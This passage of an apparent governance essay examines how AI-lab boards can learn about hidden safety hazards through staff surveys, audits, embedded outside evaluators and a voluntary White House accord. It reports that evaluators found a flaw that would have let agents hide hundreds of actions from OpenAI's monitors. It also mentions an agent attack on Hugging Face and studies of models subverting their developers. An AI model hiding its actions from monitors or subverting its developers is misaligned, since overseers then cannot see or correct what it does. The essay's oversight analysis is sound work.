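A survey can reach people who would never approach an auditor. But if the human resources department commissions the survey and presents the results, they can be softened before they reach the board, as in any other report. Directors could instead hire the survey firm themselves, approve the questions and receive the results no later than management does.

Besides the usual statements about whether managers put safety ahead of deadlines, directors could ask about warnings:

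- In the past year, did you notice a safety problem that directors should have known about?
- Did you tell someone who could act on it?
- Did anyone tell you what happened next?
- Did a report to the board leave out or soften something your team had found?

If 100 employees reported noticing such a problem and 60 of them said they had told someone, directors would have a first estimate of how often employees speak up, without anyone having to describe the hazard. The estimate would probably be too high, because people overstate how often they give warnings, as the plank experiments showed.

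Small teams need special protection, because the people who know most about a model's dangers may be a team of only three. Readers can sometimes work out a team's score even when the survey firm withholds it. If a department of twelve averages 3.5 and the other nine people average 4.0, the three must average 2.0 (12 × 3.5 − 9 × 4.0 = 6, divided by 3). A minimum group size, such as ten, must therefore apply to every group whose score someone could find by subtraction. To reach that minimum, the survey firm can merge small teams that do similar work.

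Survey researchers can ask the most sensitive questions using a technique called randomised response. Each employee secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" therefore proves nothing about the person who gave it. But if 60% of employees answer "yes" when asked whether they withheld a concern, about 20% did (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6). With 400 answers, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the technique works for a whole company but is too imprecise for a team of ten.

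Managers can raise a survey score without changing how they treat safety. They might schedule the survey just after a popular decision, leave out contractors, or hint that a low score will lead to an audit. Tying bonuses to the score would encourage all of this. Directors can make it harder by setting the survey's date and wording themselves, keeping the score separate from pay, and comparing each team's score with records of how many launches went ahead with unfinished tests.

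They should also look at who did not answer. If 300 of 500 employees respond and 30 of them admit to withholding a concern, the share of all employees who withheld one could be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Frightened employees may well be overrepresented among the 200 who did not respond.

AIWI and Coventry University started a survey that is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its topics include barriers to speaking up, how concerns are evaluated and which channels people use. AIWI was still recruiting participants in June 2026 and does not appear to have published any results.

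AIWI's survey also shows how hard it is to combine anonymity with reliable answers. Participants need not name their employer, and AIWI promises to collect no metadata. To detect impostors, it asks questions that only insiders should be able to answer, but it also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. A nervous employee could find the two statements about metadata hard to reconcile. AIWI does not intend to compare companies, so directors would not learn much about their own company even from a finished report.

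### Outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic

Evaluators who run their own tests can find hazards that no employee has reported or noticed. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

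OpenAI closely controlled the visit, during which the evaluators had escorts and used devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. It is unclear whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee read the full report.

The two organisations also investigated the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though this time the investigators could disclose whether it had removed something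 important.

OpenAI also limited the scope to the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July, excluding earlier incidents in training, the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack. The investigators could therefore explain a great deal about what the agents did, but they did not ask which employees had noticed something or whom they had told. In its own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI examined why its safeguards had failed and said it had hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

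Wijk and colleagues disclose another kind of pressure in a footnote. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. This influenced their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Evaluators who need a company's goodwill for access have some of the same reasons to be cautious as its employees.

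On 12 September, Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, access similar to an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter from a group of evaluators, who argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

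In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers much broader access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms at length, and they differ considerably from METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
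|---|---|---|
| Team | Six researchers | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, data and records, depending on the evaluation |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone OpenAI has not approved |
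| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can request removal of narrow categories of information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Information from staff | No special restriction reported | Needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |

The last row matters most for hazards that only employees know about. If an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning, and no document confirms it, OpenAI in effect decides whether Apollo can publish the finding. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how this limits its conclusions. These rules concern publication, so directors may still be able to ask to hear everything Apollo learned. Apollo's four topics are whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted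 it in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. None covers how OpenAI treats its employees' warnings.

Even generous access has practical limits. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Anthropic had compared METR to the examiners that regulators station in large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams with decades of experience behind them. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both can be right, because METR may find serious problems in the areas it examines and still know little about the rest. Employees could help it choose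 where to look if they believe Anthropic really wants them to talk.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies committed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes in full:

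1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

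The internal team resembles the audit function Schuett wanted, but the Accord does not require it to be independent of management. The fourth commitment is the most valuable for directors, because outside findings would go to them as well as to executives. None of the four mentions employees' warnings, so a company could fulfil all four without its board learning what worried its researchers.

Supporters can argue that a voluntary accord takes effect immediately, while Congress might need years to pass a law. Methods for auditing AI developers are also immature, and a statute could entrench poor ones. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the commitments a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in AI. The Accord says that turning the steps into law may make sense as the technology develops. The Accord may already have had some effect, since OpenAI cited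 it when signing the November agreements. Mowshowitz is less pleased with the citation, because OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge and may be retreating from it.

The main objection is that the companies still decide how much anyone can check. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government has appointed no common auditor and there is no single testing method. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) argue that under such a regime a company shares only what it wants and hides the rest.

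Koch and his co-authors emphasise that OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers two days after the signing. This is weak evidence for their argument because the reasons for the dismissals are disputed. OpenAI's disclosure record is stronger evidence, since the company kept at least one incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Koch co-founded AIWI, so he is not a neutral observer.

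AI companies' self-policing may become harder to replace. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin claims that Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would prohibit states from requiring independent evaluations. If Congress passed such a bill without adding a federal requirement, outside evaluators would still need the companies' consent.

### Which tool finds what

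| Tool | What it can detect | Who controls access | Who receives the findings | How a poor climate weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Skipped tests, and warnings that never reached the board | The board, if management cooperates | The board, usually its audit committee | Employees write less down and answer narrowly |
| Compliance review | Broken promises in the safety framework | The company, by contract | The board and management | Employees censor themselves in interviews |
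| Staff survey | How many people withheld concerns, and roughly where | Whoever commissions it | Directors, if they commission it | Frightened employees skip it or give safe answers |
| Embedded evaluators | Hazards in models and safeguards, including some that staff missed | The company | The company, and the public after redactions; the board too under the Accord | Employees avoid them or don't point out where to look |

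Embedded evaluators depend most on the safety climate when they need staff to tell them which of thousands of records matter, and least when they test models directly. A survey can reveal that people who work on monitoring are withholding concerns. Directors can then send auditors or evaluators to look for flaws in the monitoring system, which a survey can't identify. Surveying staff first would also make better use of a small evaluation team like METR's.

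David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned around the time of the October dismissals and argued that people need to look beyond specific rules or laws to culture. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees, because people who are determined to game a rule will find a way. This is a good reason not to rely on a checklist, but a weaker argument against checks that expose the gaming. If a company's hotline received no safety reports in a year, but a survey found that 20% of its 500 employees had withheld a concern, directors would know that about 100 people had stayed silent. They could learn this even in a poor safety climate, as long as employees trusted the survey more than the hotline.
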